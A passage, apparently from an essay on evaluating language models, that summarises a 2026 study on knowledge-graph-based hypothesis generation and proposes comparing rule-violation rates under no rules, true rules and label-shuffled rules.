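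In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), models proposed scientific hypotheses from a knowledge graph. A small, well-chosen part of the graph gave most of the benefit of the whole graph, while entity names alone gave almost none. But the measures reward agreement with the graph, so they don't show whether the hypotheses were any better.

Neither study tested rules, but developers can use the same design for them. They can run a model with no rules, with the true rules, and with the same rules after shuffling the labels, and count how often its outputs break the true rules in each case. If all three violation rates are low, the model already follows the rules even when they aren't supplied. If all three are high, supplying the rules has little effect, and the developers need a checker or a constraint layer.
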